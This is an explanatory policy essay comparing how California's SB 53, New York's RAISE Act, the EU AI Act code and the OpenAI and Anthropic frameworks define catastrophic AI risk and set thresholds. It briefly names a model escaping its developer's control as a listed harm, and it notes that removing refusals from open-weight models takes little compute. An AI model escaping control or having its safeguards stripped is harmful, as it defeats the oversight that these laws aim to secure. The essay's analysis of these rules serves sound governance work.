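California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

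- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by deception, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Negotiation seems to have shaped the threshold for the number of victims more than calculation did. The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis, but by September 2025 the Assembly was working with 50.

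SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, so a model that poses a catastrophic risk can still go on sale. A "large frontier developer", with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

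New York's version was originally much stricter. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops that ban and copies California's definition almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

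These two laws may not last in their current form. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the concept of "systemic risk" and does not set a number of deaths. Roughly, a model poses systemic risk if it is highly capable and could have serious, widespread effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

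Developers decide for themselves where the line falls. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels of ability, explains which safeguards each level requires, and leaves a safety margin. It may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

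CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must define these levels in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a finished model. The constraint is fairly weak, because the code allows a company to update its framework as long as it records and explains the change, and a risk estimate can be as vague as "moderate".

The EU can do more than the American states when it disagrees with a company. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says it prefers to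 start with technical discussions.

The EU also requires companies to report much smaller incidents, including deaths and severe harm to physical or mental health, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed or wounded 35 people, which is below California's line, and advice about guns isn't on California's list anyway. In the EU, a developer would probably have to report a similar attack if its model had contributed.

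### Open weights and people who modify them

None of these laws exempts the most dangerous open-weight models. In California and New York, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing its weights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU excuses free, open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

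The EU code asks for safeguards that can withstand retraining, and one option it lists is keeping the weights private at first. Developers must also protect their weights from theft until they publish them. A closed model is exempt from this duty if some open-weight model is already more capable. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it also means each stronger open release relaxes this duty for other developers.

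California avoids one version of this problem. Its definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that GLM-5.3 gives it too.

People who remove a model's safeguards mostly fall outside all three laws. Under the most natural reading of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a person becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10^26 operations himself, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who knowingly helps with a crime, but the AI laws rely on the original developer to foresee what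 others will do with the weights.

### The companies' own thresholds

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or withholds release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is rated High if it could make existing ways of causing such harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones.

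For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic training make a known weapon. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do all the work without people. In hacking, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws by itself. A Critical model can do this against many well-defended critical systems, using previously unknown flaws.

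A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In November 2026 OpenAI began requiring written safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also began requiring a review when a model moves from research to staff use, and another when it moves to release. For an open-weight model, a High rating comes close to a ban on release, because few of the safeguards that would satisfy the policy still work after release.

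Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for known and novel biological and chemical weapons. The lower threshold concerns helping people with basic technical training make existing weapons, and the higher one concerns new weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, so the company filters dangerous requests and better protects the weights against theft. In November 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which is meant to bring even stronger protections.

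| Rule | What counts as serious | Does it have to happen at once? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property | Yes, in a single incident | Published plans and assessments, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Yes | Much the same, with faster reporting and higher fines |
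| EU AI Act and code | Systemic risk, at levels each company sets | No | The company must make the risk acceptable before release; the EU can fine it or order a withdrawal |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The harm has to be immediate or beyond remedy | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) |
| Anthropic, for biology | Help with known weapons, or with novel ones | The test is ability, not an incident | Filters and secure weights, then stronger protections |

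A company's threshold applies only to that company. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

### A million frauds or one attack

Suppose criminals use a model to commit a million frauds of just over $1,000 each, and one attacker uses it to destroy just over $1 billion worth of data. Both amounts exceed California's $1 billion line.

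The frauds would probably not count. Theft by deception is on California's list, but each theft is about a million times too small. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a lawyer might argue that a million frauds by one agent in one campaign are a single incident. That argument would be very hard to make if thousands of unrelated people committed the frauds.

The attack is large enough and happens at once, but it counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The man behind the 2025 extortion campaign gave the agent instructions and worked with it as it broke into networks, so even a billion-dollar version of his campaign might not qualify. The hacker who left his agents to attack shopping websites for hours comes closer to qualifying. Some of the damage might not count either, because lost business isn't clearly a loss of property, and SB 53 excludes falls in a company's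 share price. The oversight test doesn't apply to biological attacks, so one would count however closely a person directed the model.

The best argument for a single-incident test is that society can recover from fraud and adapt to it, but may not get a second chance after a pandemic. Fraud is already a crime, banks can block payments, and if losses rise, a government can tighten the rules the next year. OpenAI applies similar reasoning in its framework, which tracks only harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied.

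A test that added up small harms would cover almost any tool. GovAI estimates that a tool involved in just 0.2% of the world's cybercrime contributes to more than $1 billion in harm a year. Email certainly exceeds that amount. Legislators could instead count only the harm a model adds, but nobody can yet measure such a small increase.

However, a pensioner who loses her savings to fraud rarely gets them back, and a million uninsured people may suffer more than one insured company that loses the same total. Criminal law punishes the fraudster if the police can find him, but he is often abroad. It does little about the AI developer, who might be able to make all of these frauds slightly harder with one change.

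Which side is right depends on what crossing the line triggers. A narrow definition makes sense for a law that blocks releases, because a mistake would take a useful model away from everyone. But SB 53 doesn't block releases, and legislators could easily extend its reporting duties to harm that accumulates. For instance, they could ask large developers how many accounts they banned for fraud each year and how much those users had stolen. The EU's definition is already closer to this because it covers effects that spread widely. A company could in principle have to treat mass fraud as a systemic risk, although it isn't one of the four risks that the code always requires companies to treat that way.

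### Why training compute is a weak threshold

In California and New York, these definitions of harm apply only to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. The two laws have the same scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If that is right, some of the most capable models in the world were not frontier models under SB 53, so its duty to publish a risk assessment with each release did not cover them. Anthropic publishes such assessments anyway, but a more secretive developer could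 decline. Kaplan also said that outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high, so a regulator can't easily work out from public information which models qualify.

Computing power measures how much work went into training, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same work. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of five every year. Matching a model that needs 10^26 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. An equally dangerous model would then fall below the American line within a year and below the EU's within two.

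Open-weight models can slip under the line in the same way. A common rule of thumb is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of tokens

Large models often use only a small share of their parameters for each token. A hypothetical model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Its developer could also train it on the answers of a much larger model, and the computing used for that larger model would presumably not count toward either threshold.

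Laws still use compute thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training, while nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether outsiders can check. Capability tests do badly on both points, since even the testing software can change the result, as it did for GLM-5.3 in Japan.

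It therefore seems reasonable to use computing power as an easy way to decide who must run capability tests, provided that regulators can add smaller models when there is reason to worry. The European Commission can already do this by designating models below 10^25 operations. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

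### Deriving a threshold from estimated harm

Policymakers could instead set a threshold by starting from the harm itself. Murray and colleagues built SaferAI's nine models of cyber misuse partly to help them do this. The researchers divide each kind of attack into steps, then ask experts how an AI model with a given score on tests of hacking ability would change each factor in the formula for yearly harm. They repeat the calculation many times with different values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the result is.

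To set a threshold, a regulator would choose the most additional harm it will accept, then find the test score at which a model would cause that much.

In an invented example, 500 offenders each attack 20 small companies a year. Two percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $250,000, so losses total $50 million a year. A regulator will accept at most $25 million more. Experts estimate how the success rate rises with a model's score on a hacking test. They also expect that publishing the model's weights would increase the number of offenders by half, because no provider could ban offenders from using it.

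| Score on the test | Estimated success rate | Extra yearly harm, closed model | Extra yearly harm, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | $0 | $25 million |
| 40% | 3% | $25 million | $62.5 million |
| 60% | 4.5% | $62.5 million | $119 million |
| 80% | 7% | $125 million | $212.5 million |

The threshold is a score of 40% for a closed model and 20% for an open-weight one. Two equally capable models can therefore deserve different treatment, even though the regulator accepts the same level of harm from both.

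The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues reaches the same conclusion without numbers. Under it, developers should weigh four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three exceeds what society can withstand. The framework sets lower capability thresholds for open-weight models because publishing weights makes a model available to everyone from ordinary users to well-funded teams. It also bases the assessment on what a well-resourced team could turn the model into, not on how the model behaves on release.

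The result places each model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can publish green models with standard precautions. Yellow models need a restricted or staged release, and the framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example. Developers should suspend the release of red models. If a published model later turns out to be red, only hosting sites, defenders and governments still have options to respond.

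The framework considers society's defences, which is an improvement on most company policies because the same hacking ability does less damage when people install updates faster. But it leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment", so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, and an outsider couldn't show that either was wrong. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, so as that frontier advances, a model with the same dangerous abilities could qualify for them simply by coming out later. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

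A numerical threshold would be easier to check, but many of the numbers behind it are guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Score on a hacking test | Measured, though it depends heavily on how testers set up the model |
| Cost of running the model | Measured |
| Past attacks and losses | Partly measured, because many victims never report |
| Number of offenders | Mostly expert guesses |
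| How a test score changes the success rate | Expert guesses; trials with people could measure some of it |
| How many more people would misuse open weights | An assumption |
| How defenders will react | Left out of SaferAI's models |
| How much extra harm is acceptable | A political choice |

The link between test scores and success matters most in the example and has the least evidence. If the true success rate at a score of 40% were 6% instead of 3%, the extra harm from a closed model would be $100 million, four times the limit. Errors of that size are quite possible, since the human experts and the language model in SaferAI's study sometimes disagreed by more than that. To allow for this, a regulator could set the threshold well below the calculated score and raise it as trial results replace the guesses.

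The EU code leaves each developer to decide how much extra harm is acceptable. More research can't settle that question, and most of the people a cyberattack or an epidemic would hurt have no say in the decision.
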